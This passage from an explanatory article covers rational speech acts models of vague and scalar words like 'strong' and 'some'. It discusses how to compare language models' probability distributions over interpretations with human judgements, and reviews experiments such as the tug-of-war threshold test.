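| 30 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.135 | 30% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.176 | 40% |
| 70 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.134 | 30% |

Raising the threshold makes the sentence more informative but less likely to be true, so the middle value is the most probable, though the other two keep some probability. Averaged over all three thresholds, Jack's expected strength is about 67, and the probability that Jack is stronger than average rises from 50% to 88%. With a fuller set of thresholds, and with "weak" as another alternative, Goodman and Lassiter's listener settled on a strength about one standard deviation above the mean, which would be 70 on this scale.

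Vagueness follows from the uncertainty about θ. In the small example, a player with a strength of 60 counts as strong with probability 0.7 and a player with a strength of 40 with probability 0.3, so both are borderline cases. The same uncertainty can explain the sorites paradox. Most people accept that somebody slightly weaker than a strong person is also strong, but repeating that step often enough implies that everybody is strong. Lassiter and Goodman argue that the premise seems right because the threshold is very unlikely to fall between any two neighbours in a long chain of people, even though it almost certainly falls somewhere in the chain.

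Context enters through P(s). For "Mia is tall", P(s) represents the listener's beliefs about heights in the WNBA or among three-year-olds, and the rest of the calculation can stay the same.

### Sentences as conditions on a program

Goodman and Lassiter put these pieces into a general theory of sentence meaning. A listener's knowledge is a probabilistic program that generates possible situations, and a sentence is a condition that removes the situations in which it is false. Their example is the game of tug-of-war, in the programming language Church. In the version that Lipkin and colleagues later used, the line about strength is the first of these three. The other two add a sentence, with a threshold of 70, and a question:

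```
(define strength (mem (lambda (player) (gaussian 50 20))))

(condition (> (strength 'jack) 70))

(query (strength 'jack))
```

The first line draws each player's strength from the bell curve. The word mem stores the number, so that Jack has the same strength in every match. The second line is the meaning of the sentence, and the third is a query for Jack's strength. The simplest way to run the program is to draw a strength for Jack, discard it if it is 70 or less, and repeat. About 16 draws in 100 are kept, and their average is the 80.5 in the table above.

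Goodman and Lassiter's own program also includes genders, teams of one to six players, matches, and a random amount of effort. The team that pulls harder wins. Their scale puts the average player at 0. If Jane beats Bob one-on-one, her expected strength rises to about 0.7. If we then learn that Bob is extremely weak and of a different gender, the estimate falls back almost to 0, because nearly anyone could have beaten him. The program needs no special rule for this drop, which follows from running it with one more condition. Sentences can add conditions in the same way. For example, "Bob is the weakest player" lowers the estimate of Jane's strength again without stating any number.

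The same method assigns probabilities to the interpretations of an ambiguous sentence. "Most players played in some match" can mean that a single match included most of the players, or that most players played in at least one match, not necessarily the same one. With twelve players and two teams per match, a single match can include more than half of them only if each team has at least four members. When the program has ten matches, small teams are enough to make the second interpretation true, so the listener assigns it a higher probability. When there is only one match, the two interpretations are equally probable.

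All of this took a great deal of writing by hand. Somebody had to supply:

- the program that describes the game;
- a dictionary that links each word to code, such as "strong" to a player's strength, and "most" to a comparison of two counts;
- the rules for combining the words' meanings, including those that produce different scopes;
- the other things that the speaker could have said, with their costs;
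- the value of α and the starting probabilities for θ.

The game covers a dozen people and a few dozen words. Each new subject needs a new program, and the calculation grows quickly because the listener must consider every alternative utterance in every state for every threshold. Lipkin and colleagues note that phrases such as "somewhat strong" make the calculation larger still, and they tested whether a language model could estimate the distribution over θ directly. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) instead had a language model write the programs.

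### Objections to RSA

The choice of alternatives matters more than the small example suggests. A speaker could also say "some but not all". If that phrase has no cost, a speaker who knows that Alex left a cookie will say "some" only one time in three, as often as a speaker who knows that Alex ate everything. Hearing "some" then doesn't help the listener tell the two cases apart, and the probability that Alex left a cookie drops from 75% to 50%. Giving the longer phrase a cost of 1 raises the probability to 63%, and a cost of 3 raises it to 73%.

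Four words do take more effort than one, and there is also direct evidence that listeners consider how much effort or money a message takes. Goodman and Frank describe experiments in which messages had prices in dollars, or in which the speaker had to type on a slow on-screen keyboard, and people's interpretations shifted as RSA predicted. Everyday messages have no stated prices, so researchers use the number of words or their frequency as a substitute. Goodman and Frank also list the source of the alternatives as an open question. Children's behaviour suggests that this question applies to people as well as to models. Most five-year-olds in one study accepted "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three horses had jumped, so they apparently did not infer "not all". Yet three-year-olds can make similar inferences in picture games where they can see the alternatives.

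Another objection is that a modeller with enough free choices can produce almost any number. The probability of "some but not all" rose from 75% to 94% when α went from 1 to 4. It also rises to 94% with α still at 1 if there are four cookies and the model treats each possible count as a separate state, as Degen's version does. "Some" then leaves the literal listener with four possibilities instead of two, so a speaker who knows that Alex ate all four says "some" only one time in five. Neither way of dividing up the possibilities is obviously correct.

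Researchers can limit this freedom by measuring what they would otherwise assume. Frank and Goodman measured their participants' starting beliefs separately, and *Fixing free parameters* uses people's estimates of what laptops, sweaters and watches cost. The model's successes are more convincing when it predicts a change, such as the weaker inference from a speaker who has not opened every letter, because changing α does not produce that pattern. As Goodman and Frank acknowledge, RSA is a framework for many different models. One failed prediction is therefore evidence against a particular version but does not refute the framework.

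Using a single α for everyone may also be wrong. In most experiments, people did no better than chance on puzzles that needed more layers of reasoning than the three above, but in one study about 15% of participants seemed to use more. Mayn's doctoral thesis studies such differences between people. A close fit to the average bet does not show that any one person reasons the way the model does.

The most serious challenge comes from linguists who think that grammar often produces the "some but not all" reading, as though the sentence contained an unspoken "only". Their best evidence is sentences like "Exactly one letter is connected with some of its circles". If letter A is connected with some but not all of its circles, and letter B with all of its circles, the sentence is literally false, because both letters are connected with at least one circle. Yet in some experiments people accepted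 a reading on which it is true, that exactly one letter is connected with some but not all of its circles. Basic RSA cannot produce this reading, because the literal listener gives a probability of 0 to any state in which the sentence is false. The imagined speaker therefore never uses the sentence in that state, and the pragmatic listener rules the state out.

Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2014) reply by treating the word's meaning as uncertain, much as Lassiter and Goodman treat θ. The listener considers speakers for whom "some" means "at least one" and speakers for whom it means "some but not all", and infers the word's meaning along with the facts. Goodman and Frank report that a model of this kind fitted the results of large experiments well where basic RSA did not. Bergen, Levy and Goodman concede part of the point, because "some but not all" is now one of the word's possible literal meanings.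 How listeners choose between the meanings remains in dispute, and RSA offers a way to calculate that choice.

There are other explanations of how thresholds are set. Kennedy and Xiang, in *Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention*, contrast the probabilistic account with one in which convention sets the threshold wherever a scale has an end. A theatre is empty only if it is completely empty, and a pole is bent if it bends at all. This is simpler than probabilistic inference for such words, but strength has no natural maximum on which to base a convention. Qing and Franke (2014) offer another probabilistic model, in which the threshold depends on which use of the word would communicate best in the context. They differ from Lassiter and Goodman in how they calculate the probabilities for θ, but both models need a distribution.

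### Why one formula cannot be the reference answer

A benchmark could score "Jack is strong" against a formula with a fixed threshold, strength(Jack) > θ. With θ = 70, the formula excludes every strength up to 70, but the listener in the worked example gives a 52% chance that Jack's strength is below 70. With θ = 50, the expected strength is nearly right, at 66 instead of 67, but the formula makes it certain that Jack is above average, while the listener leaves a 12% chance that he is not. Any other threshold has the same defect, because a formula can only allow a strength or exclude it.

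Scoring by logical equivalence makes this worse. If the reference answer has θ = 60, a parser that writes 55 gets the same zero as one that writes 5. Adding more reference answers helps with a question about hotel ratings but not here, because accepting every threshold that some sensible listener might choose would mean accepting most of the scale, and 60 would score no better than 20.

Leaving θ open in the reference avoids having to choose a number, but a parser could then write the formula without using the context, as it could for Mia's height.

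"Some" has the same problem, with only two possible states. The formula ∃x (Cookie(x) ∧ Ate(alex, x)) leaves out the inference that Alex did not eat every cookie. Adding "and not all" makes that inference certain, but the listener in the example is only 75% sure of it. The reference answer therefore has to include that 75% probability. For "strong", it has to include a probability for each threshold (30%, 40% and 30% in the small example). The parser then has to output a set of probabilities too.

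## How to measure a distribution over interpretations

Accuracy is misleading when the right answer is a set of probabilities. Suppose 60% of people take "Return the rating of each hotel" to mean the guest rating and 40% take it to mean the star rating. A model that always chooses the guest rating agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that chooses each reading as often as people do agrees only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Accuracy is therefore higher for the model that never gives the minority's reading. If the reference answer is the majority's choice, the first model scores 100% and the second 60%.

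Most tests of pragmatic understanding are open to this problem. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such tests, describes multiple-choice questions with one correct interpretation as a common format. A better test compares the model's probabilities for the possible interpretations with people's, which requires a way to obtain both and a way to measure the difference.

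### Getting probabilities from a model

One method scores a fixed list of candidates. For "Jack is strong", Lipkin and colleagues wrote eleven formulas that differed only in the threshold, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They took the probability that code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, gave to each string, and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

share of formula i = pᵢᵗ ÷ (p₁ᵗ + p₂ᵗ + … + pₙᵗ)

Here p is the string's probability, and the exponent t is the inverse of the usual temperature. Suppose three formulas have probabilities of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. Their shares are 57%, 29% and 14% if t is 1, but 76%, 19% and 5% if t is 2. Lipkin and colleagues set t for each sentence by fitting the model to people's answers on the other sentences in the experiment. Human data therefore affect the width of the model's distribution but not the order of the candidates, which is the same for any positive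 t.

String probabilities measure wording as well as meaning, which causes several distortions:

- **Equivalent formulas split the probability of one meaning.** Suppose a model gives each of two interpretations a probability of 0.4, but writes one of them in two equivalent ways, with 0.2 each. A list with one formula per interpretation then shows 67% against 33% instead of an even split. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, avoid this by counting all SQL queries that return the same requested information as one answer.
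- **Longer strings get lower probabilities**, because the token probabilities are multiplied together. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, include scores that average over the tokens.
- **Common numbers get higher ones.** A model may favour 50 because 50 is frequent in text. Tsvilodub and colleagues also test a correction that divides an option's probability by its probability without the context. If 50 has a probability of 0.30 after "Jack is strong" and 0.40 without the sentence, its ratio is 0.75. If 70 goes from 0.10 to 0.20, its ratio is 2, so the sentence has made 70 more likely.

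Many companies also hide the probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) reports that OpenAI stopped giving users the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its models. Most services now show only the few most probable tokens, according to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), so the tokens for a plausible but unpopular interpretation may be missing.

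Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's probabilities. The researcher asks the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning and counts them. With 100 samples, an interpretation with a true share of 60% will usually come out between 50% and 70%. Samples drawn under a grammar mask carry the mask's bias.

Instruction training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, causes a worse problem by narrowing the outputs. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, answered A in all 200 separate calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

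Jang and colleagues compared three families of models before and after instruction training. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of probability in the wrong place. The average error rose from about 0.20 before the training to between 0.34 and 0.54 after it. For OLMo-2, whose developers release the model from every training stage, the error rose at each stage, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. Training another model on more ordinary text, mostly code, did not increase its error, which suggests that the instruction training itself causes the increase.

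Raising the sampling temperature does not undo this. At a temperature of 1, a model choosing between A and B answers A 70% of the time if its raw score for A exceeds its score for B by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85. GPT-4o's gap exceeded 14 on some tests, so it would need a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2. Further training works better. *Sample What You Say* (2026) found that one to three hours of training on a graphics processor substantially improved a model's ability to sample from a distribution it had stated.

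The remaining method is to ask the model to rate each interpretation, say from 1 to 5, or to state a percentage for each. Tsvilodub and colleagues advise against ratings, which took more computation and brought no clear gain. Stated percentages do better. On 100 questions from US opinion surveys, Jang and colleagues got an average error of 0.22 with a single request for the percentages, compared with 0.46 when they simulated 100 respondents per question. But *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that models' stated confidence in an answer falls mostly between 80% and 100%, usually on a multiple of five.

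### When the methods disagree

The choice of method can change the conclusion. Hu and Levy tested six models on grammar by comparing the probabilities of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They then asked the same models which sentence was better English. Comparing probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking. The two methods agreed less the further the question was from plain next-word prediction. A model can therefore answer a question about language wrongly even when it gives the right sentence a higher probability.

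Tsvilodub and colleagues tried five methods on the same multiple-choice items about irony, metaphor, indirect requests and other pragmatic phenomena. For one GPT model, three of the methods were each best on some of the phenomena. The most stable method across models was to label the options A, B and so on and compare the probabilities of the labels. A researcher who tried all five methods and published only the best result could make a model look much better than it is, so the method needs to be chosen in advance.

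With newer models, asking for percentages often works better than reading token probabilities. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models predict the spread of human responses, found this to be true for every instruction-trained model. This is consistent with Hu and Levy, who tested which sentences a model itself treats as good English. *SimBench* instead tests predictions about a population, and a model can describe a population accurately without behaving like it.

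Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measured this gap by comparing the percentages that three open models stated with their token probabilities on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The two methods had the same top answer on only 56% to 68% of the questions. A parser writes its formulas according to its token probabilities, so a model that states a 60–40 split for the hotel question may still write the guest-rating query every time. Stated percentages suit a system that shows users several interpretations in order of likelihood, but they don't predict which query a parser will write when it returns only one.

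Model rankings depend less on the measurement method than scores do. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), stated distributions were usually more accurate than sampled ones, but the model rankings from the two methods were positively correlated.

### Getting probabilities from people

Lipkin and colleagues asked each participant to read a sentence about Jack and set a slider to the threshold it implied, then counted the settings at each of the eleven thresholds. They had 29 usable participants in one experiment and 30 in the other, so each person accounts for more than three percentage points of the distribution. The alternative is to ask each person for graded judgements, as Frank and Goodman did when their participants divided $100 among possible answers.

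These methods can give different results because a 60–40 split can arise in two ways. Everyone may be 60% sure of the guest rating, or six people in ten may be certain of it while the other four are certain of the star rating.

| Population | Each person picks the likeliest interpretation | Each person divides 100 points, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is 60% sure of the guest rating | 100% to 0% | 60% to 40% |
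| Six in ten are certain of the guest rating, four in ten of the star rating | 60% to 40% | 60% to 40% |

Asking people to choose one interpretation doesn't show how unsure each person is. Having them divide points among the interpretations does, but averaging those points across people hides how much they disagree. Keeping each person's points separate shows both. This matters because listeners who are unsure can ask what the speaker meant, while if listeners are certain and disagree, some of them will misunderstand without noticing.

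The same problem affects the sliders. A rational speech acts model calculates one listener's uncertainty about θ, but the spread of thirty slider settings comes from thirty listeners. The two match only if each person's setting behaves like a random draw from a shared distribution. If people instead report the middle of the range they consider reasonable, the spread of settings will be too narrow.

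The form of the question also affects people's answers, as Tsvilodub and colleagues point out, so people and models should get the same form. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by generating both the web page for participants and the prompt for the model from a single description of the experiment. It includes 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning converted to this format, some of them on pragmatic language use.

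### Jensen-Shannon distance

Once there are two distributions, P for people and Q for the model, a common way to compare them is the Jensen-Shannon distance. It measures how far each is from their average, M:

distance = √((KL(P, M) + KL(Q, M)) ÷ 2)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up p × ln(p ÷ m) over all the interpretations, where p and m are the probabilities that the two distributions give to an interpretation. Suppose people are evenly split, so P is (0.5, 0.5), and the model always picks the same interpretation, so Q is (1, 0):

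1. The average M is (0.75, 0.25).
2. For people, KL is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.75) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.25), which is −0.203 + 0.347 = 0.144.
3. For the model, KL is 1 × ln(1 ÷ 0.75) = 0.288. The other interpretation adds nothing because its probability is 0.
4. The average of 0.144 and 0.288 is 0.216, and its square root is 0.46.

The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to √(ln 2), or about 0.83, for distributions with no interpretation in common. Comparing P directly with Q by KL divergence would give infinity here, because the model gives probability 0 to an interpretation that half the people choose. Comparing each with the average of the two avoids this.

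Some researchers use base-2 logarithms, which makes the maximum 1 and changes the 0.46 to 0.56. Others report the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* reports divergences of 0.61 to 0.64 between the flight destinations that a Llama model picked one at a time and the percentages it stated. These correspond to distances of about 0.8, which is close to complete disagreement if the logarithms are natural.

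The measure ignores how close interpretations are to each other, which suits the two hotel ratings but not thresholds. If everyone sets the threshold for "strong" at 70, models that always output 60 or always output 0 both get the maximum distance. Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, multiplies each piece of misplaced probability by how far it would have to move, so the two models score 10 and 70. Wu and colleagues use earth mover's distance for sliders and the Jensen-Shannon measure for choices between categories.

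### Calibration and proper scoring rules

Researchers more often check a model's probabilities for calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out as predicted. This check needs only one outcome per case, but an uninformative model can pass it. Suppose 90% of people choose the first interpretation for half of the sentences in a set, and 90% choose the second for the other half. A model that always gives each interpretation a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated, although its Jensen-Shannon distance from people is 0.32 on every sentence. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *ProbabilityBench* about a model that always reports the overall frequency of an outcome. Their test uses simulated cases, such as loan defaults, for which they can calculate the true probabilities exactly.

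Calibration also goes wrong if "as predicted" means agreeing with the majority. In the 60–40 example, a model that gives the guest rating a probability of 0.6 matches the majority every time, so it would count as underconfident, and correcting it would push that probability towards 1. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that this kind of calibration is unsound for any task on which people inherently disagree. They propose comparing the model with people on each item, by how often people choose each answer, how they rank the answers and how divided they are.

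A proper scoring rule gives a model its best average score only when the model reports the true probabilities. One example is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to a person's actual choice. The table shows the measures for the hotel question, with people split 60–40.

| Model's probabilities (guest, star) | Agreement with a random person | Jensen-Shannon distance | Average log loss |
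|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 60% | 0.40 | Infinite |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 58% | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 52% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

Log loss, like the Jensen-Shannon distance, ranks the faithful model first. It also works with one human answer per sentence, so it suits a large collection of sentences that few people have judged. But even a perfect model scores 0.67 here, because people disagree. On real data nobody knows this minimum, so log loss alone doesn't show how much a model could still improve. With many judgements per sentence, the Jensen-Shannon distance is easier to interpret.

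### Baselines and noise ceilings

To judge whether a distance of 0.25 is good, one needs to know what a model would score without understanding the sentence, and what a perfect model would score given the noise in the human data.

As a baseline, Lipkin and colleagues randomly reassigned the human percentages to the eleven thresholds 10,000 times and counted how often the model's distribution was closer to a shuffled version than to the real one. This test is easy to pass because people's answers form a smooth hump and shuffled answers are jagged. A model could do well just by putting a hump in roughly the right place. A more demanding baseline would be the model's own distribution for a sentence that gives no information about Jack's strength.

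An even split over all the options is another necessary baseline. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely a model's stated answers matched their survey responses. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian responses were spread almost evenly over the options, so any near-even set of percentages would match them closely.

The noise ceiling is the best score that the human data allow. With 30 participants and a true split of 60–40, the observed share for the guest rating could easily be 69%. A model that gave exactly 60% would then have a distance of 0.07 from the observed split, the same as the distance between an even split and the true distribution. Thirty participants are therefore too few to distinguish these two models on one sentence.

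Researchers usually estimate the ceiling by randomly splitting the participants into two halves and comparing them. Wu and colleagues did this 100 times per experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a perfect match, the halves differed by 0.05 on text experiments, and the best of 50 models differed from people by 0.10. Each half is noisier than the full sample, so the true ceiling is slightly better than this estimate. Wu and colleagues asked models to state percentages, because sampling a model repeatedly gave nearly the same answer each time. Their models date from April 2024 to April 2026, so later ones may have narrowed the gap.

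They also repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new averages matched the original ones more closely (R² = 0.84, where 1 is a perfect fit) than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did (0.62), so unreliable experiments don't fully explain the gap between the model and people.

### Sentences with many valid continuations

A language model's probabilities are less accurate where many continuations are possible. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) calls a text ambiguous if it could continue in several ways, as "the cat sat on the" could, even if it has only one meaning. The paper measures ambiguity as an effective number of options, which is 2 for an even split between two tokens and 1.4 for a 90–10 split.

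In their mathematical analysis of a model's final layer, a context with k equally likely continuations takes about k times as much storage as a context with one. Such a context also takes longer to learn, because each continuation appears less often in training. To test this, they trained a small network on text generated from known word frequencies, so they could calculate the correct probabilities. Among contexts that were equally common in training, those with more continuations had larger errors, and the network gave some probability to words that never follow them.

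Nobody knows the right probabilities for real text, so Zucchet and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter model as a stand-in and compared a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family with it. The smaller model's probabilities again differed more from the larger model's where there were more options, which is only indirect evidence that either model is wrong. Scaling up reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For semantic parsing, these results suggest trusting a model's probabilities less for "strong", which allows many reasonable thresholds, than for a question with two readings.

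A standard measure of a model's uncertainty samples several answers, groups them by meaning and calculates how spread out they are. When a question has one right answer, a spread means that some of the samples are wrong, so the measure helps show when the model's probabilities are unreliable. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measure fails when there are several right answers. Asked to name one princess in *Frozen*, a model that answers Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33% scores as uncertain. But it exactly matches the reference distribution, which is the proportion in which the two names appear in Wikipedia's statements of the fact. A model that always answers Elsa scores as certain and is further from the reference. The paper proves that no calculation on the model's distribution alone can determine whether it is accurate, because the same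 distribution could be exactly right or badly wrong depending on the reference.

The study tested seven such measures on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A measure's score was how often it correctly ranked two questions by the model's error, so guessing would score 0.5. The measures scored 0.65 to 0.91 on questions with one answer and 0.49 to 0.67 on questions with several. The reference probabilities came from counts in Wikipedia, which may not match what people would answer, but counts from other large text collections gave similar results.

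Questions with several readings cause the opposite error. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that a model looks too uncertain when a question has many valid answers, and too certain when the question is ambiguous, because it settles on one interpretation. Tang and colleagues add that the model may lack the information for the other interpretation. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film, and a model with information about only one of them will give a single confident answer. If a model writes ten identical queries for "Return the rating of each hotel", all returning the guest rating, that may be the obvious reading, or the model may have overlooked the star rating.

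## What tests of pragmatic interpretation have found

Lipkin and colleagues ran what is still the most direct test of a language model as a parser of pragmatic sentences. They compared the thresholds a model gave to sentences such as "Jack is strong" with the thresholds people chose. Later studies cover more kinds of pragmatic meaning and much newer models, but most score a choice between answers or a number on a scale, not probabilities over formulas.

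### The tug-of-war test

The prompt opened with the Church program for the tug-of-war game, in which players' strengths follow a bell curve around 50. The program also gives each player a laziness, which is the chance that the player pulls at half strength in a match. A comment in the code adds that a strength of 50 is about average. The prompt then asked for translations of statements about the game, without any worked examples, and finished with one sentence written as a comment. Lipkin and colleagues measured the probability that code-davinci-002 gave to the line of code that could follow:

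```
;; Condition: Jack is strong
(condition (> (strength 'jack) 50))
```

They did this for each of the eleven thresholds from 0 to 100 and compared the rescaled probabilities with the slider settings of 60 participants, 30 in each of two experiments.

The first experiment paired 18 sentences with formulas. Nine sentences used "strong" or "not weak", some with qualifiers such as "pretty" or "very", and had formulas of the form strength > θ. The other nine used "weak" or "not strong" in the same way and had formulas of the form strength < θ. Each group included a non-vague control sentence, such as "Jack has at least average strength".

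The second experiment tested context with a new version of the program that put players in beginner, intermediate and professional leagues, with average strengths of 30, 50 and 70. Each of the 18 sentences combined "very strong" or "at least average strength" with a league, named exactly ("for a beginner"), by a synonym ("for a novice") or by an allusion ("for someone new to the game").

| Sentences | Formula | Matches with people |
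|---|---|---|
| "Strong", with or without a qualifier | strength > θ | All |
| "Not weak" and its variants | strength > θ | Half |
| "Weak", "not strong" and their variants | strength < θ | None |
| The two controls in the first experiment | one of each | Both |
| Sentences about leagues | strength > θ | 17 of 18 |

A match means that the model's distribution was significantly closer, by Jensen-Shannon distance, to people's answers than to shuffled versions of them. For "Jack is strong", the model put most of its probability on thresholds above 50, and for "very strong" the probability shifted to higher thresholds. For the sentences about weakness, the model consistently set the threshold too high, so it counted too many players as weak. For example, moving the threshold for "weak" from 30 to 50 raises the share of players counted as weak from 16% to 50%.

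### How much the matches prove

Beating shuffled answers is easy. Suppose people and a model had these distributions for "Jack is strong", with nothing on the other thresholds:

| θ | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 10% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The model's thresholds are ten points too low throughout, averaging 59 instead of 69, and the distance between its distribution and people's is 0.33. But fewer than 1 in 100 ways of shuffling people's percentages across the eleven thresholds come closer to the model, so it would easily pass the test. Because the test is so lenient, the failures on "weak" and "not strong" are more informative than the successes.

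Lipkin and colleagues fitted the temperature to people's answers, which also helped the model by setting how widely its probabilities spread. The temperature could not change which threshold the model rated most probable, and the model got that threshold wrong for "weak".

The model also had less to do than a parser normally would. Lipkin and colleagues fixed everything in the formula except the number, including the direction of the inequality. Rescaling the eleven probabilities then hid how much probability the model gave to other code, such as a range with an upper and a lower limit, which might suit "somewhat strong" better. Nine of the 18 sentences about leagues were controls, which required even less, because a model can get them right by finding the correct league in the prompt and copying its mean. The other nine, such as "very strong for a novice", are the real test of context, and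 the model matched people on eight of them. That is still impressive, because the model had to connect "novice" with a line of code about beginners and then work out what "very strong" means there.

Lipkin and colleagues tested only one adjective and one language model. They did not run a rational speech acts (RSA) model on the same sentences, so it is unclear whether the language model came closer to people's interpretations than an RSA model would have, or whether an RSA model would have handled "not strong" better.

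### Inference or learned regularities

Lipkin and colleagues consider two explanations for the successes. The model may implicitly carry out something like a pragmatic listener's inference, or the statistics of ordinary text may be enough to produce the right thresholds without any calculation about possible players and speakers. They think their data partly support the second explanation. On their account, a model can retrieve common inferences, but this shortcut fails on negated sentences, which people may have to work out as they hear them. They also point out that children learn words like "short" later than words like "tall".

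The thresholds moved with the league, which rules out the simplest version of the second explanation, that the model has memorised one number for "strong". But a learned habit of placing "very strong" some way above whatever average the prompt gives would produce the same movement. An RSA listener also considers how much players vary and what else the speaker could have said. Lipkin and colleagues kept the standard deviation at 20 in every league and never changed the alternatives, so their data cannot separate the habit from RSA inference. If the standard deviation were 10 in a league with a mean of 50, a listener who places a strong player one standard deviation above the mean would expect a strength of 60 instead of 70. A model that ignored the change in standard deviation would be following a habit.

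The failures may also have a simpler cause. The program has a variable called strength, so a model has to reverse the scale to translate "weak". Repeating the test with a variable called weakness would show whether the model struggles with negative words in general or only with words opposite in meaning to the variable name.

### Choosing between interpretations

Multiple-choice tests can cover more of pragmatics than a test of one adjective. In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) used questions about seven phenomena: polite deceit, indirect requests, irony, breaches of Grice's maxims, metaphor, humour and the coherence of two sentences. In one question, Nate is heading for the door when his wife asks whether he is going out and gestures towards the full garbage bag. Two of the options are that she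 wants him to take the garbage out and that she wants to know his plans. The other two are distractors that share words or associations with the story. The researchers compared the probabilities that each of seven models, the largest being OpenAI's text-davinci-002, assigned to the answer numbers. The human results came from 374 people.

The two best models, text-davinci-002 and Flan-T5 XL, were near human level on some tasks. When text-davinci-002 was wrong, it usually chose the literal answer, as people also did when they missed the intended one. Two mid-sized models chose the literal answer more often than the intended one, and the smallest performed at about chance. The larger models could evidently interpret the literal meaning but sometimes failed to infer the intended one. The hardest tasks involved humour, irony and Grice's conversational maxims. Text-davinci-002 picked people's preferred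 punchline only 55% of the time.

Hu and colleagues then removed the stories and left only the remark and the question. Accuracy fell most for irony, for both people and models, which makes sense because "Oh, it is so pleasant here" is ironic only if the children are fighting in the back seat. But when they scrambled the order of the words in the story, the models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. A model that can answer from scrambled words is probably relying more on cues such as "angry" than on what happened in the story. Hu and colleagues did not test people on the scrambled versions, but they expect people would do much worse.

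They offer much the same two explanations as Lipkin and colleagues. The models may have no representation of what speakers think and may rely on patterns in text, or they may have learned a rough representation from training on text. The experiments do not distinguish between the two. All of these models are very old, so the error patterns matter more than the scores.

### Models as speakers

RSA also predicts what a speaker will say, and a model could interpret sentences well but choose its own words badly. Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, tested word choice with a game much like Frank and Goodman's three shapes, in which a speaker has to describe one object so that a listener can pick it out from several.

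They gave Llama3-8B-Instruct 2,940 games of this kind, each with seven pieces of furniture, and asked it to describe one piece in as few words as possible. They compared the probabilities of its possible descriptions with those of an RSA speaker that gives shorter descriptions higher probability. Over all the descriptions of an object, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 using a simple rule to determine which descriptions were true. This mostly reflects Llama's ability to tell true descriptions from false ones. Among the descriptions that Llama rated highest, the correlation ranged from −0.25 to 0.50. Llama rated literal descriptions that listed every feature above shorter ones that would have identified the piece.

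Jian and Siddharth compared the model with RSA, a theory of how speakers choose their words, but not with human speakers. If people also name more features than they need to, the model could be closer to them than to RSA. The study also tested only one small model.

### Later tests with numbers

The closest successor to the tug-of-war test is *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), which is based on a party game. A speaker sees a target number on a scale between two opposites, such as hot at 0 and cold at 100, and gives a short clue, from which a listener guesses the number. For a target of 70 on the hot–cold scale, the clue was "early winter", and the average guess was 76. The study covered 50 pairs of opposites with two targets each, used 708 participants and collected 40 guesses per clue.

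The best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, came close to human accuracy, and their average guesses correlated with people's at above 0.9. Several generations of models have since replaced them. Their guesses varied much less than people's, which a correlation between averages cannot show. For example, a model that always answered 76 for "early winter" would match people's average guess exactly. All of these models had been instruction-trained, which narrows a model's outputs, and the study did not fit a temperature to people's answers. In the tug-of-war test, the fitted temperature would have hidden this kind of fault.

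*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found that a model's ratings of sentences with "even" and "only" differed in the same direction as people's, but by more. People rated sentences with "even" at 2.07 on average and sentences with "only" at 4.31, while the model's averages were 1.41 and 5.00. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) found that models could interpret adjective–noun pairs that were new to them, but did not reproduce the full spread of human answers.

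Vague words matter most in practice when software has to act on them. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and recorded the percentage of time the model entered. Ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", produced only five different typical values:

| Word | Typical allocation |
|---|---|
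| moderately | 45% |
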